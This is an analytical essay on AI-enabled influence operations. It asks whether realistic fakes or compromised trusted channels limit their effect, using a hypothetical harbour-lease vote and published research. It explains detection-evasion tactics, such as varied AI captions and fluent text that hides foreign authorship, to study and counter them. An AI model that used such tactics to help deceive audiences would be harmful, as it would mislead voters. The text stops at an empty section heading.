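# Trusted channels or realistic fakes: what limits AI-enabled influence operations

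## What an influence operation needs: content, a channel and an audience

An influence operation is a coordinated effort to shape what an audience believes or does while hiding who is behind it or how it works. Governments, state media, domestic political operators and marketing firms with paying clients all run them. Definitions vary slightly. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) defines them as efforts to manipulate public discourse that typically conceal their origin, sponsorship or coordination. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) defines them as deceptive attempts to sway opinion or politics by people who hide their identity or intentions. Neither definition requires the message to be false, so a true article paid for by a hidden sponsor can be part of an influence operation. Someone who publishes a false article under their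 own name and believes it is not running one. Meta uses a narrower concept, "coordinated inauthentic behaviour", in which fake accounts are central. Its *Q4 2024 Adversarial threat report* explains that its investigators look at how a network behaves rather than what it posts.

Generative AI, meaning models that produce text, images, voices and video on request, has made convincing material easy to make, and much of the policy response has been to try to detect or label that material. But an influence operation also needs a channel to an existing audience, such as a newspaper, broadcaster, popular account, messaging group or chatbot. AI has removed operators' main obstacle if that obstacle was making good fakes, but if it was finding people who would listen, making fakes easier to produce matters less and labeling them doesn't address the main obstacle.

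### One message, from draft to belief

Suppose the town of Port Ellery is about to vote on leasing its harbour to an allied navy, and a foreign government wants the lease to fail. Its operators decide to claim that the council admitted in a secret memo that the lease would close the fishing grounds, though no such memo exists.

Nimmo and Hutchins (2023), in *Phase-based Tactical Analysis of Online Operations*, draw on the cases that Meta's investigators handle to divide online operations into ten phases. The early phases are mostly preparation before any writing: operators get email addresses and accounts, give the accounts stolen or computer-generated profile pictures, study the target, and test what the platform removes. Then a person or a language model drafts the memo and a dozen posts in the voice of worried locals.

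The operators can publish the memo on their own pages and hope people find it, which Nimmo and Hutchins call "post and pray". A Russian operation known as Secondary Infektion once posted a blog about European politics on a forum devoted to Pakistan's civil service. Alternatively, the operators can target particular people with advertisements, local hashtags or an email to the town's newspaper. The operation's fake accounts then amplify the memo by sharing it, which raises the share count without adding readers. The operators need authentic engagement, which means views, shares and replies from real people outside the operation. A resident of Port Ellery reads the claim only after that, and may or may not believe it and perhaps vote differently.

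Nimmo and Hutchins's model has no phase for that last step. They limit the model to what investigators can observe or establish with high confidence, and a change of mind leaves few traces online. Most of the public record of influence operations has the same gap. It includes plenty about what operators posted and where, but little about how the posts affected people.

### Realistic content and borrowed channels

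Content realism is how well an item passes for what it pretends to be, such as a real recording, a genuine council memo or a post by a native speaker. An article about Germany in the Russian campaign that OpenAI disrupted in 2026 failed in this respect. It referred to "the Svetofor coalition", meaning the "traffic-light coalition" of socialists, liberals and greens. *Svetofor* is the word for traffic light in Russian and several related languages. A language model that writes fluent German avoids that kind of mistake. Realism is different from persuasiveness, since a forged memo about parking permits could be undetectable without changing anyone's views.

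Channel compromise means gaining the use of a trusted channel without its audience knowing. Operators can do that in several ways, here applied to an invented newspaper, the *Port Ellery Gazette*:

- Takeover is unauthorised control of a real channel. The operators steal the password to the *Gazette*'s Facebook page and post the memo there.
- Planting is getting a real outlet to publish material under a false identity or false pretences. "Anna, a retired harbour clerk", emails the memo to the editor, who prints it.
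- Impersonation is copying the name, look, face or voice of a trusted source without controlling its channel. The operators build a copy of the *Gazette*'s website at an address one letter off.
- Hidden purchase or ownership puts the channel itself in the operators' hands. A shell company buys the *Gazette*, keeps the staff and orders the story.

All of these have real counterparts. Nimmo and Hutchins describe Ghostwriter, which combined hacking with disinformation; "Alice Donovan", an invented writer under whose name Russian military intelligence submitted articles to news websites; and Doppelganger, a Russian operation that copied European media outlets' websites. As an example of hidden ownership, Anthropic cites an investigation that found the Wagner Group, a Russian mercenary company, had created and funded a radio station in the Central African Republic. An operator can also own a channel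 openly, as a state broadcaster does, without compromising anything.

Channel compromise can mean takeover alone or, more broadly, everything on the list, and the answer to the main question depends on which definition is used. Nimmo and Hutchins write that spies are the main culprits in takeovers and that influence operations use takeovers only in some circumstances. Under the narrow definition, then, a great many operations involve no channel compromise, and the claim that it is the larger danger has to rest on a modest number of takeovers. The broad definition includes so many of the ways to reach a real audience that "successful operations compromise channels" is almost true by definition.

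The broad sense also groups together quite different acts. The ten-phase model puts impersonation under disguising assets, submitting articles to real outlets under targeted engagement, and takeover in a phase of its own. Buying a newspaper would fit best under acquiring assets. A stronger password protects the *Gazette*'s page but doesn't help with an editor who trusts Anna. Impersonation is hard to classify because it uses a newspaper's reputation without gaining its readers. The copied website starts with no visitors, and how well it works depends largely on how good the copy is, so it could equally be classed under realism.

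Even taking over an existing account may bring less of an audience than its follower count suggests. OpenAI's *Operation “VAGue Focus”* (2025) describes an X account with 17,000 followers, used by a network that wrote its prompts in Chinese. Someone had opened the account in 2014 under another name, posted for three days and left it silent until mid-2024, so anyone who followed it in 2014 had not done so for geopolitical news. OpenAI considers this pattern typical of compromised and repurposed accounts, and advises caution about the follower count.

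### The Breakout Scale

Investigators need to judge whether an influence operation is failing or needs an urgent response while it is still running. The usual tool is the Breakout Scale, which Ben Nimmo, then at the research firm Graphika, proposed in 2020 in Brookings' *The Breakout Scale*. Anthropic and OpenAI now use it to rate the operations they disrupt. Nimmo restated it in a chapter of the collection on investigative practice by Jackson, Smith and colleagues (2022), which is the source of the examples below. The scale rates an operation by how many communities have encountered its material and how many platforms the material is on. A community is a group of like-minded people who share a source of news, such as a Facebook group or a local paper's readership. Platforms include newspapers, broadcasters and celebrities' public statements.

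| Category | How far the material has travelled | Example |
|---|---|---|
| One | One community on one platform | Twitter bots that repost one another while outsiders ignore them |
| Two | One community across several platforms, or several communities on one platform | Secondary Infektion, which posted forged documents on more than 300 platforms and forums and usually drew no real users |
| Three | Several communities on several platforms | Spamouflage, a pro-Chinese network, when influencers in four places from Hong Kong to Venezuela spread its posts in late 2020 |
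| Four | Mainstream media repeat it uncritically | A 2017 *Los Angeles Times* article containing two tweets from the Internet Research Agency, a Russian "troll farm" |
| Five | Celebrities or politicians amplify it | Jeremy Corbyn, then leader of the UK opposition, presenting trade documents that Secondary Infektion had leaked |
| Six | It causes, or credibly threatens to cause, action in the real world | Pakistan's government summoning the Swiss ambassador over an event run by the long-lived Indian Chronicles operation |

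The 2020 version also put any operation that included a call for violence in Category Six. The 2022 chapter requires a credible risk of violence, with signs of both intent and ability, so a vague threat no longer qualifies. Nimmo applies the categories more readily to moments in a campaign than to the whole campaign. Secondary Infektion, for example, was in Category Two for nearly all of its run and reached Category Five once, weeks before a British general election.

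The Breakout Scale measures how far an operation spreads. Nimmo calls it a measure of "potential impact", reasoning that an audience may see a message and remain unmoved, but an operation has failed if no audience sees its message. Brookings presents the scale as a way to gauge impact without measuring changes in the targets' behaviour. EU DisinfoLab's *Decoding disinformation impact frameworks and indicators* (2025), which compares six such frameworks, finds that the Breakout Scale gives reach more weight than harm. The paper also distinguishes potential impact from "effective impact", meaning changed attitudes or actions, which often takes research on human subjects to establish. A partisan Facebook page with thousands of devoted followers stays in Category One as long as nobody carries its posts elsewhere, because the scale does not measure audience size.

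An operation enters Category Four because a mainstream outlet carried its material, so observing that the high-scoring operations all had help from trusted outlets only restates the scoring rule. The scale also suits operations that aim to go viral. *Towards A New Toolkit for Measuring AI-Enabled Influence Operations* argues that it misses those that work by building relationships, joining communities or talking to people one at a time through an AI system. A chatbot that spent a month arguing with 3,000 Port Ellery voters might never rise above the lowest category.

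### A simple model of effect

Spread is one part of what an operator wants. A crude model puts the rest beside it:

effect = people reached × share who accept the message × change in each person who accepts it

or E = N × a × d. Suppose the operators post their memo from new accounts and 2,000 residents see it. One in twenty believes it, and believing it raises a person's chance of voting against the lease by ten percentage points. The effect is 2,000 × 0.05 × 0.10, or 10 votes.

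If a better forgery convinced twice as many readers, the total would be 20 votes, and if it convinced every reader, 200. If the operators instead left the memo as it was and took over the *Gazette*'s page, where 60,000 people would see it, the total would be 300. The *Gazette*'s good name would probably raise acceptance too, and at 15 per cent the total would be 900. Nimmo makes the same point about media pickup in general, which gives an operation the outlet's reach and, if the outlet takes the claim at face value, its credibility.

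Doubling any of the factors doubles the result, but the factors differ in how much they can change in practice. Since log E = log N + log a + log d, the factor that varies over the most orders of magnitude accounts for most of the difference between operations. That factor is the most likely bottleneck, the step where a feasible improvement would add most to an operation's effect and a feasible obstacle would reduce it most. Acceptance cannot exceed 100 per cent, so an operator who starts at 5 per cent can increase it at most twentyfold, while reach can range from a handful of people to millions. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) reports that some AI-generated posts drew tens of thousands of views while others from the same batch drew almost none, and names the popularity of the posting accounts as a likely driver.

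Vaccine content on Facebook shows how exposure can matter far more than the persuasiveness of an individual item. *Tu crois que c'est vrai ?* (2025), a French work on how people respond to fake news, summarises a 2024 study by Allen and colleagues. They measured the effect of 130 vaccine-related items in two experiments and used the results to predict the effect of 13,206 links. They then combined these predictions with data on how many Facebook users had seen each link. Seeing a single piece of misinformation could lower the intention to get vaccinated by 1.5 points on average. But sceptical items that fact-checkers had not flagged did about 50 times more damage in total than those flagged as false, in large part because far more people saw them. These were ordinary links and the effects are partly predictions, so the study is not direct evidence about covert operators.

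The conclusion still depends on where an operator starts. If the Port Ellery team's memo were so clumsy that only one reader in 2,000 believed it, posting it on the *Gazette*'s page, with all 60,000 readers, would move 3 votes. A competent forgery would move a hundred times as many, so realism would be that team's bottleneck. The case for reach therefore assumes that fakes are already good enough, which is a factual claim about operators and audiences that can't be settled by a formula.

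The model also counts only how many people are convinced, though a memo that convinces four of seven councillors may matter more than one that convinces 4,000 residents. It assumes that the operator wants agreement, but propagandists sometimes only want people to stop paying attention to a subject, as discussed in the Georgetown McCourt School's conversation with the researchers Renée DiResta and Josh Goldstein. It also treats belief as the product of one exposure. In *Measuring Changes Caused by Generative Artificial Intelligence*, Lai, Nimmo and colleagues (2025) criticise laboratory experiments for making the same assumption, because prior beliefs and repetition also shape what people conclude. They call the link between the volume of content and the audience it reaches "complex and nonlinear".

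The most serious flaw is that the factors may not be independent, because realism can raise reach. Two Six Technologies, a company that tracks such accounts, reports that Russian and Chinese operators are using AI for translation to reach new audiences, and that they now make their accounts behave more like people, partly to avoid the platforms' bot detection. Accounts that survive keep gaining readers. Realism can also raise reach by increasing sharing. If 5 per cent of viewers share the memo and each share brings ten new viewers who behave the same way, every 100 viewers bring 50 more, who bring 25 more, and so on, until the original 2,000 viewers become 4,000. If a more believable memo raises the sharing rate to 8 per cent, they become 10,000.

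Planting shows the difficulty most clearly. Suppose a language model gives "Anna" flawless local English and a convincing life story, and these persuade the *Gazette*'s editor to print the memo. Readership rises from 2,000 to 60,000. The formula attributes the whole thirtyfold gain to reach, although realism produced it.

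## The view that content was never the bottleneck

Some researchers accept that AI has made convincing fakes cheap but expect little to change, because operators could already make fakes that were good enough. They disagree about what limits operators. Some say it is distribution, since reaching people costs far more than making the material. Others say it is the audience, because people accept messages that fit their beliefs and ignore most others, however polished. The two explanations often appear in the same essay, but they have different implications for what an operator would gain by taking over the *Gazette*'s page.

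### Making the fake is the cheap part

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, made an early version of the distribution argument in March 2023. Someone had just leaked LLaMA, a language model that Meta had meant to share only with researchers, and many experts expected a wave of disinformation. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *The LLaMA Is Out of the Bag*, the two agreed with the philosopher Seth Lazar that the cost of producing lies does not limit influence operations. They suspected that spam works the same way, because finding the few people who will fall for an email is harder than writing it. They cited a paper arguing that spammers make their messages less persuasive so that only the most vulnerable people reply.

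They also suggested that people should rethink the risk if no reports of malicious use appeared over the following months. Such reports did appear, and OpenAI and Anthropic now regularly describe operations that use their models. These reports show that operators find language models useful, but not that the models bring them an audience.

Kapoor and Narayanan set out the argument in full in June 2023, in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *How to Prepare for the Deluge of Generative AI on Social Media*. They grant that AI makes false text, images and video much cheaper to produce and may help operators sound more familiar with a foreign culture. But they hold that it does not reduce the far higher cost of getting the material into people's feeds. If the Port Ellery operators paid $200 for a forged memo and $10,000 to distribute it in the town, using a model to forge the memo for free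 would cut their bill by about 2 per cent.

Kapoor and Narayanan's main example is an AI-generated image of an explosion at the Pentagon, which spread on Twitter in 2023 and briefly affected the stock market. The image was crude, with fence bars that blurred into each other, and Arlington County's fire department was among those who soon debunked it. Kapoor and Narayanan attribute the panic to the accounts that spread the image. The hoaxer had a blue check, which made the account look like a legitimate news organisation, and several verified accounts with hundreds of thousands of followers reposted the image. They argue that an old photograph of a bombing might have worked too, and that a digital artist could have made a much better fake in ten minutes.

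One incident can't show how much the picture's quality and the accounts that shared it each contributed, because nobody posted the same picture, or a flawless one, from an obscure account for comparison. But the visible flaws did not stop the picture from spreading once accounts with large followings had shared it, and the fire department would have denied a flawless version too.

Kapoor and Narayanan make an exception for scams. They think AI does help scammers, who can now clone a voice from a minute of recording, because a scam needs neither scale nor wide distribution. One employee sent €220,000 to a foreign account, believing the boss had authorised it. Planting is closer to a scam than to a mass campaign, since "Anna" has to deceive only one editor, so by their own reasoning AI could help an operator get hold of a channel.

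Feeds like TikTok's raise another difficulty for this view. Writing about entertainment, they say that on such platforms "it only matters what the content is, not who created it", and some synthetic videos already had tens of millions of views by mid-2023. If the same holds for political material, platforms will spread content that keeps people watching, whoever posts it, and it is too strong to say that AI does nothing to make reaching people easier.

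### Seventy-eight election deepfakes

The 2024 elections gave Kapoor and Narayanan a way to check their prediction. For the Knight First Amendment Institute's *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes* (2024), they reviewed every case in a database, kept by the technology magazine WIRED, of known uses of AI to make political content in that year's elections around the world. They coded each case for intent, counting a fabricated recording of a candidate as deceptive, but not parody, a chatbot's wrong answer to a voter's question, or a speech that a candidate openly translated with AI.

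They found no intent to deceive in 39 of the 78 cases. Four of the other 39 were financial scams that used politicians' likenesses, leaving 35 deceptive cases among the 74 that involved political communication. The most common harmless use was campaigning. In 19 of 22 such cases, the campaigners apparently wanted to improve their material rather than mislead anyone. One Californian candidate who had lost his voice to laryngitis openly used a cloned voice to read out typed messages when he met voters.

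For each of the 39 deceptive cases, Kapoor and Narayanan estimated the cost of making something similar without AI, for example by hiring a Photoshop expert, a video editor or a voice actor. Their estimates were all no more than a few hundred dollars. One video had been included in the database by mistake, as it used a hired stage actor instead of AI.

Two well-known fakes could have been made without AI. Before the New Hampshire primary, voters received an automated call in which a clone of President Biden's voice asked them not to vote. The call was a fixed recording, so a human impersonator could have made it about as easily. Donald Trump shared pictures suggesting that Taylor Swift and crowds of her fans supported him. Anyone could have added a slogan to an existing photograph of Swift, and two of the pictures Trump shared were real photographs of a supporter who was also a Swift fan.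 Neither fake had to attract an audience, because an automated call rings every number on its list and Trump already had a very large following.

The study supports a narrower conclusion than its subtitle, "Political Misinformation Is Not an AI Problem". Kapoor and Narayanan measured intent and replacement cost, not how many people saw or believed a fake, and the costs are their own estimates. The database contains only cases that somebody noticed, so the best fakes are the most likely to be missing. They accept that it may have many gaps, though they note that a similar list by the German Marshall Fund, begun in September 2023, had only 133 entries. A few hundred dollars is trivial for one video, but a thousand different videos at $300 each would cost $300,000. The study shows that people could afford single fakes without AI, but this is little help in judging operations that depend on volume.

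Counts of "cheap fakes", which are material doctored or miscaptioned with ordinary tools, strengthen the case for 2024. Kapoor and Narayanan cite the News Literacy Project, which found cheap fakes used seven times as often as AI-generated content in the misinformation it recorded about that year's US election. In Bangladesh the ratio was more than twenty to one. In India someone cut the word "not" from a speech by the opposition politician Rahul Gandhi, making him appear to predict victory for the prime minister, Narendra Modi. Those ratios have probably shifted as AI has become the easier way to make almost anything. But AI tools were already widely available in 2024, and most people who wanted to mislead voters did not use them.

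### The cheapest tool that will do

*Deepfakes*, Tim Hwang's 2020 paper for NATO's Strategic Communications Centre of Excellence, had already explained why operators would stay with crude methods. A good deepfake then required a large collection of images of the target, someone able to build and train a model, and specialised processors that cost a few thousand dollars each. One state-of-the-art system used eight. By contrast, anyone could slow down a video of Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the US House of Representatives, until she seemed drunk. Another crude fake was a 1978 photograph of a Somali woman, captioned as the congresswoman Ilhan Omar, who was born in 1982.

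In a second report that year, for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, Hwang asked why a campaign would choose deepfakes over cruder fakes that are "sometimes equally as effective". The New Atlantis, an American journal about technology and society, quotes the report's answer: "propagandists are pragmatists". They have budgets and deadlines and want the most influence for each dollar. The journal adds an example from February 2022. Days before invading Ukraine, Russia apparently sent a car containing corpses over an explosive device and blamed Ukraine for the deaths. Investigators took a week to disprove the story, and by then the invasion had begun. The following month, people debunked a fake video of President Zelensky within minutes. This contrast is weaker evidence than it looks, because the physical fake was carefully made and the video was cartoonish.

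Hwang's point about prices no longer applies, as he expected when he wrote that the balance of costs would change once trained models became simple apps. The point about pragmatism still holds, but saving money, which was a reason for pragmatic operators to avoid AI in 2020, is a reason for them to use it in 2026. An operation's use of AI is therefore poor evidence that AI makes it more effective, since AI may only be cheaper than staff.

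Hwang also allowed for an exception that is missing from the distribution argument. He expected popular deepfake tools to produce plenty of samples that researchers could use to train detectors. He thought the larger danger was a small number of custom-made fakes that a well-funded campaign held back until a crucial moment. Quality matters in that case, because a fake that takes experts days to expose can have its effect before they finish. Peter Carlyon discusses a similar case in RAND's *Deepfakes Aren't the Disinformation Threat They're Made Out to Be* (2023), a fabricated audio clip of politicians rigging the Slovak election that year. People quickly called it out as fake, and the politicians whose voices it copied said it had not changed the course of the election, but Carlyon accepts that the case shows how someone could release a fake too late for anyone to refute it.

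### Demand for the message

Cost explains why operators make crude fakes but not why the fakes work. *Misinformation reloaded* (Simon, Altay and Mercier, 2023) attributes their success to demand for misinformation, and uses this to answer three common fears about AI: that it will increase the quantity of misinformation, improve its quality and tailor it to individuals.

On quantity, they argue that more false material leads to more consumption only if people want more than they can already find. Misinformation is plentiful and seldom behind a paywall, yet the average internet user consumes very little of it. A small, vocal group consumes most of it, and its members differ from other users in their strong partisanship or low trust in institutions rather than in their access. Conspiracy theories are easy to find online everywhere, but they are more popular in more corrupt countries.

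On quality, they reply that most people get their news from a handful of popular outlets and would never see the improved fakes. AI can also improve reliable news. They calculate from earlier work that, to shift the balance towards misinformation, AI would have to raise the appeal of misleading content 20 to 100 times as much as that of reliable content. This range can be reconstructed from the share of misleading articles in what people read. If someone reads 99 reliable articles for every misleading one, making the reliable articles 1 per cent more appealing has about as much effect as making the misleading one 100 per cent more appealing. If misleading articles make up 5 per cent of the total, the ratio falls to about 20.

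That calculation covers everything people read. An operator with one forged memo only needs to change some votes on one harbour lease, and the 99 reliable articles may not mention the lease. Simon, Altay and Mercier also caution that nearly all their evidence comes from wealthy democracies with competitive media.

On tailored messages, they argue largely from distribution. AI might write a better message for each reader, but the cost of reaching people "remains a bottleneck", they say, citing Kapoor and Narayanan. Kapoor and Narayanan borrowed from them in turn, and their study of the 78 deepfakes put much of the emphasis on demand. Successful misinformation, Kapoor and Narayanan wrote, is aimed at people who already agree with its broad message and examine it less closely, so extra supply mostly competes for the same readers. They thought this explanation fitted best in polarised countries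 with close races, where the main parties reach voters about equally well and people already have all the (mis)information they want.

Some people don't need to believe a fake to pass it on. RAND's Carlyon describes an AI-generated picture of football fans in Madrid holding an enormous Palestinian flag. It looked like a video game, but millions of people viewed it, and Carlyon thinks they did so because they found its meaning heartening. A more realistic version would have added little for them.

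The demand argument implies that the factors in E = N × a × d are not independent, because the people most willing to accept a message are often those it changes least. Suppose 5,000 convinced opponents of the Port Ellery lease see the memo and 90 per cent believe it. If belief makes each of them one percentage point more likely to vote against the lease, the operators gain 45 votes. If the same share of 5,000 undecided residents believed it and each became ten points more likely to vote against the lease, the operators would gain 450. An operator who counts views and approving replies can't tell the two groups apart.

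After the 2024 elections, Simon and Altay extended the argument in *Don't Panic Yet* (2025). They write that attention is "the main bottleneck" because voters at election time already have more messages than they can take in. Even messages that get through seldom achieve much. In one experiment, 1.7 million persuadable voters each received an average of 754 political advertisements over eight months, with minimal effect. Simon and Altay make an exception for subjects on which little information circulates, where AI-generated material might have a stronger effect. A small-town harbour lease could well be such a subject.

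Their comparison of sources is directly relevant to channel compromise. They argue that a poor video from an old smartphone shared by the BBC will have far more impact than a high-quality video shared by a typical social media user, because people trust the BBC to have checked it. AI can improve the video but "can hardly be used to increase the perceived trustworthiness of the source". They also ask why AI content from untrusted people would confuse anyone, so long as mainstream outlets and trusted influencers don't misuse AI. Outlets have good reason not to misuse it, since being caught would ruin most of them.

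That reassurance depends on trusted outlets controlling what appears under their names. An operator who takes over the BBC's account, or deceives one of its editors, benefits from the BBC's reputation without having to protect it. The reason Simon and Altay give for most fakes failing therefore also explains why a takeover might succeed.

### Russian accounts on Twitter in 2016

*Exposure to the Russian Internet Research Agency foreign influence campaign on Twitter* (Eady, Paskhalis and colleagues, 2023) is one of the few studies to measure who saw a covert campaign, though that campaign predates generative AI. The researchers surveyed 1,496 American Twitter users in several waves during the 2016 presidential election and matched each person's answers to the posts that had appeared in their feed. They estimate that posts from the Internet Research Agency, the Russian troll farm, could have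 reached 32 million US users in the eight months before the vote.

One per cent of respondents accounted for 70 per cent of the exposures to those posts, and 10 per cent accounted for 98 per cent. In the last month of the campaign, respondents' feeds contained on average about four Russian posts a day, against 106 from national news media and 35 from politicians. The median respondent saw no Russian posts. People who called themselves strong Republicans had about nine times as many Russian posts in their feeds as Democrats or independents.

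Eady and colleagues also compared respondents' views and preferences before and after the exposure. They found no meaningful relationship between seeing Russian posts and changes in opinion on eight policy issues, in how far apart people thought the candidates were, or in voting. They estimated that exposure was associated with a fall of 0.18 percentage points in the vote for Trump, with a 90 per cent interval from a 1.15-point fall to a 0.78-point rise. Trump won Wisconsin by 0.77 points, and Michigan and Pennsylvania by less. The results make a large effect unlikely, but they don't rule out one about the size of the margins in those three states, which decided the election.

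These figures are consistent with both explanations. One per cent of the Russian accounts supplied 89 per cent of the Russian content in people's feeds, so nearly all the accounts had little audience, as expected under the distribution argument. But most exposure came through retweets by ordinary users whom the respondents followed, rather than directly from the Russian accounts, and the share from retweets reached 75 to 80 per cent by election day. Those users presumably shared what they liked, so demand was producing the distribution, and the posts mainly reached people who already favoured Trump.

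The study's data are observational, cover only Twitter and record what appeared in people's feeds, not what they read. They also leave out the hacking that was allegedly part of Russia's wider effort. Eady and colleagues caution that their estimates depend heavily on the small group who saw most of the posts, and that the relationship might have been different in another audience. The null result applies to a campaign that relied on its own accounts and on sympathetic users. It would be a mistake to extend it to an operator who uses an outlet with a different audience, such as a local newspaper that undecided people read.

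### Channels for hire in India and Taiwan

Interviews published in September 2025 were conducted with people in Taiwan and India who defend against propaganda, such as fact-checkers, journalists and officials. The interviewees in India also included influencers, political consultants and advertisers who make it. Most interviewees were experts or elites. None of those in Taiwan were propaganda creators, so the evidence on why people use AI comes mainly from India.

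The Indian creators mostly wanted to persuade, and they often made the use of AI obvious. Ritwick Shrivastav, a political consultant, described making a picture of a candidate cartoonish so that nobody would mistake it for a photograph. A realistic picture would have brought legal trouble and no extra benefit. Shrivastav said that people who understood the narrative "do not care whether the image is real".

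The interviewers reject the claim that distribution is the bottleneck, at least for operators with money or technical skill, though they think it does limit amateurs who make fakes at home. A political campaign can hire influencers, pay content farms to post, or message people directly on encrypted apps. Some content farms build audiences to sell access to them. The interviewers also find demand too simple an explanation, because it leaves out what the tools make possible.

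Much of this disagreement is about price. Secretly hiring an influencer is both a distribution cost and, in the broad sense, channel compromise. Kapoor and Narayanan are wrong about what holds back well-funded operators if such channels are cheap and plentiful, though they may be right about the channels that matter if only the weak ones are cheap. The interviews show that a market exists, but not what a trusted outlet would cost or how many of a hired account's followers would accept an out-of-character message.

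According to the interviewers, the main restraints on creators were law, reputation and social context. Balram Vishwakarma, who runs a successful Instagram page and a marketing firm, said that deceiving people would lose him future work. Indian fact-checkers saw use of one voice-cloning service fall after it introduced a fee of a dollar a month, because payment tied users to their identities. Eve Chiu, who heads the Taiwan FactCheck Center, recognised that a video of an American politician backing a Taiwanese party was fake without any technical analysis, because the *New York Times* and the BBC would have reported a real statement of that kind. Anonymous operators in other countries run many covert operations, and the interviewers acknowledge that law and reputation do little to restrain such operators, though checks like Chiu's still work against them.

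The interviews also contain evidence that AI affects distribution. An Indian influencer explained that varied AI-written captions help a paid hashtag to trend, because fact-checkers soon notice identical ones. In Taiwan, errors in converting mainland China's simplified characters to traditional ones used to give operators away, but AI now removes those errors. Audrey Tang, then Taiwan's digital minister, compared the flood of posts before an election to a denial-of-service attack, in which an attacker overwhelms a website with traffic. No single post in such a flood has to convince anyone, and AI helps by keeping the posts online and making them look like the work of many people.

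### What each view predicts

The clearest tests separate the effect of a fake's quality from the effect of the channel that carries it. None of these researchers stated their predictions in quite this form, but their arguments imply the following.

| What limits operations | A realistic fake with no established channel | A crude fake on a trusted channel | What would count against the view |
|---|---|---|---|
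| Distribution | Hardly anyone outside the operation sees it | It spreads widely, and better quality would add little | Realistic fakes from new accounts regularly find large audiences while crude ones don't |
| Demand and social context | It usually sinks, but it can spread if a ready audience wants the message, and so could a crude version | Many people see it, those inclined to agree accept it, and few others change their views | A trusted channel changes the views of many people who were not inclined to agree |

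Evidence that realistic fakes do much better than crude ones, on the same channel and with the same message, would weaken both views. Hwang's held-back fake is the exception to both, because its quality delays its exposure.

Only unwelcome or surprising claims can separate the two views, because both predict that a welcome claim on a trusted channel will spread. Simon and Altay note that people change their factual beliefs at once when sources they trust agree, as happened when Queen Elizabeth II died. A single hijacked outlet can't produce that agreement, and other outlets will usually contradict it within hours. Their argument therefore implies that a takeover could make many people believe in an event briefly, but long enough to move a market or start a panic, without changing their political loyalties. If influence operations lack only distribution, the effect should last longer and change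 opinions too.

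## The view that realistic content changes the threat

Kapoor and Narayanan treat most fakes as replaceable, since an old photograph or a hired actor could usually have done the same job. Other researchers think a convincing fake can do things that a crude one can't, whoever posts it. The law professors Robert Chesney and Danielle Citron set out much of this argument in *Deep Fakes* (2019), first circulated in July 2018. They wrote about recordings, and a group including Josh Goldstein and Renée DiResta later extended the argument to text.

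The view combines four claims, any of which could be true without the others. A recording of a person carries that person's authority. Fluent text hides the fact that its author is foreign. A convincing fake released just before a vote can reach voters before the correction does. And once people know that convincing fakes exist, guilty people can dismiss real evidence as fake.

### The authority of a recorded voice

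If a stranger posts that the mayor of Port Ellery took a bribe, readers have only the stranger's word for it. But if the stranger posts a fake recording of the mayor discussing the bribe, the evidence seems to come from the mayor, so listeners have less reason to ask who posted it. Voice cloning is a form of impersonation, but it relies on the credibility of the person impersonated and doesn't require a newspaper's.

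Chesney and Citron illustrate this with two hoaxes by the Internet Research Agency, one about a chemical disaster in Louisiana and one about an Ebola outbreak in Atlanta. They argue that the hoaxes failed to spread far because the operators had no evidence to offer and anyone could check the facts. They then imagine the Atlanta story with a fake recording in which the head of the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention calls for a cover-up.

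Chesney and Citron also see distribution as less of an obstacle than Kapoor and Narayanan do. A handful of media companies once controlled access to large audiences, but now users pass material to one another. They cite a study of 126,000 news stories on Twitter, in which false stories were 70 per cent more likely than accurate ones to be retweeted. Bots shared both kinds equally, so the difference came from people, perhaps because the false stories were more novel. A sufficiently shocking recording might therefore reach a large audience through users' sharing alone. But the study didn't test whether convincing fakes spread more than crude ones, and a crude fake can be just as shocking.

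A doctored picture from 2018 suggests that a fake's quality would matter when there are few other ways to expose it. The picture showed a survivor of the Parkland school shooting tearing up the US Constitution. In the original, the survivor was tearing up a shooting target. Chesney and Citron give three reasons why the harm was limited: the original was already in wide circulation, journalists were watching the gun-control debate closely, and the fakes were poor. A fake recording of a private conversation has no original to compare it with. In a town like Port Ellery, there may also be few journalists watching, so people would have to rely mainly on flaws in the fake to detect it.

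A human mimic could exploit the same authority, as Kapoor and Narayanan pointed out about the Biden robocall. Voice cloning matters more for people no mimic has learned to imitate, such as a council clerk or a local reporter.

### Text without an accent

In October 2021, OpenAI, the Stanford Internet Observatory and Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology gathered 30 experts to discuss what language models would do for propagandists. The resulting report, *Generative Language Models and Automated Influence Operations* (Goldstein et al., 2023), describes how investigators had been catching foreign accounts. The clues were often small, such as a misused idiom, a repeated grammatical error, or a backtick where a native writer would type an apostrophe. Identical posts also exposed networks of automated accounts.

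Longer articles carried other risks. Russian military intelligence ran a site called Inside Syria Media Center, whose invented journalists placed articles in sympathetic publications. These fake journalists began to plagiarise one another, and an editor asked about a submission, got an odd reply and started investigating. Operators linked to the Internet Research Agency went back to hiring real freelancers, who looked into the publications they were writing for and exposed them too. A language model writes original articles in seconds, so operators no longer need to copy articles or hire freelancers.

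Some of that gain is in reach, since accounts that escape removal keep gathering followers. Goldstein and colleagues add that the threat of removal discourages propagandists from developing detailed personas, which take longer to build but can be more persuasive. If fluent text makes removal less likely, building these personas becomes worthwhile.

They also worked out when a model is cheaper than a human writer. Suppose a writer produces L posts an hour, a reviewer can check R posts an hour, and a share p of the model's posts are usable. If the model costs almost nothing to run, it is cheaper whenever

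R / L > 1 / p.

If one post in five is usable, generating posts with a model breaks even when a reviewer can read five posts in the time it takes to write one. Current models produce usable posts far more often than that. Kapoor and Narayanan could accept this calculation and reply that it only lowers the cost of writing posts, which was already the cheap part of an influence operation.

Their reply is weaker where an operator can gain access just by sounding local. Goldstein and colleagues describe a field experiment in which researchers sent 7,132 US state legislators more than 30,000 emails, half written by students and half by GPT-3, a language model from 2020. The legislators answered GPT-3's emails slightly less often on some topics and showed no detectable difference on others. Anyone who writes like a constituent can reach a legislator by email, and an operator who gets a legislator's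 attention this way doesn't need a large audience.

But investigators have always had evidence besides language errors. Meta's investigators look mainly at how a network behaves, and Goldstein and colleagues expected bot detection to shift to other signals as text improved. They also listed the means to distribute material as a requirement separate from a capable model, access to it and a susceptible audience. Their report is therefore compatible with much of the distribution argument, and adds that detection limits distribution and better text makes detection harder.

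### The last hours before a vote

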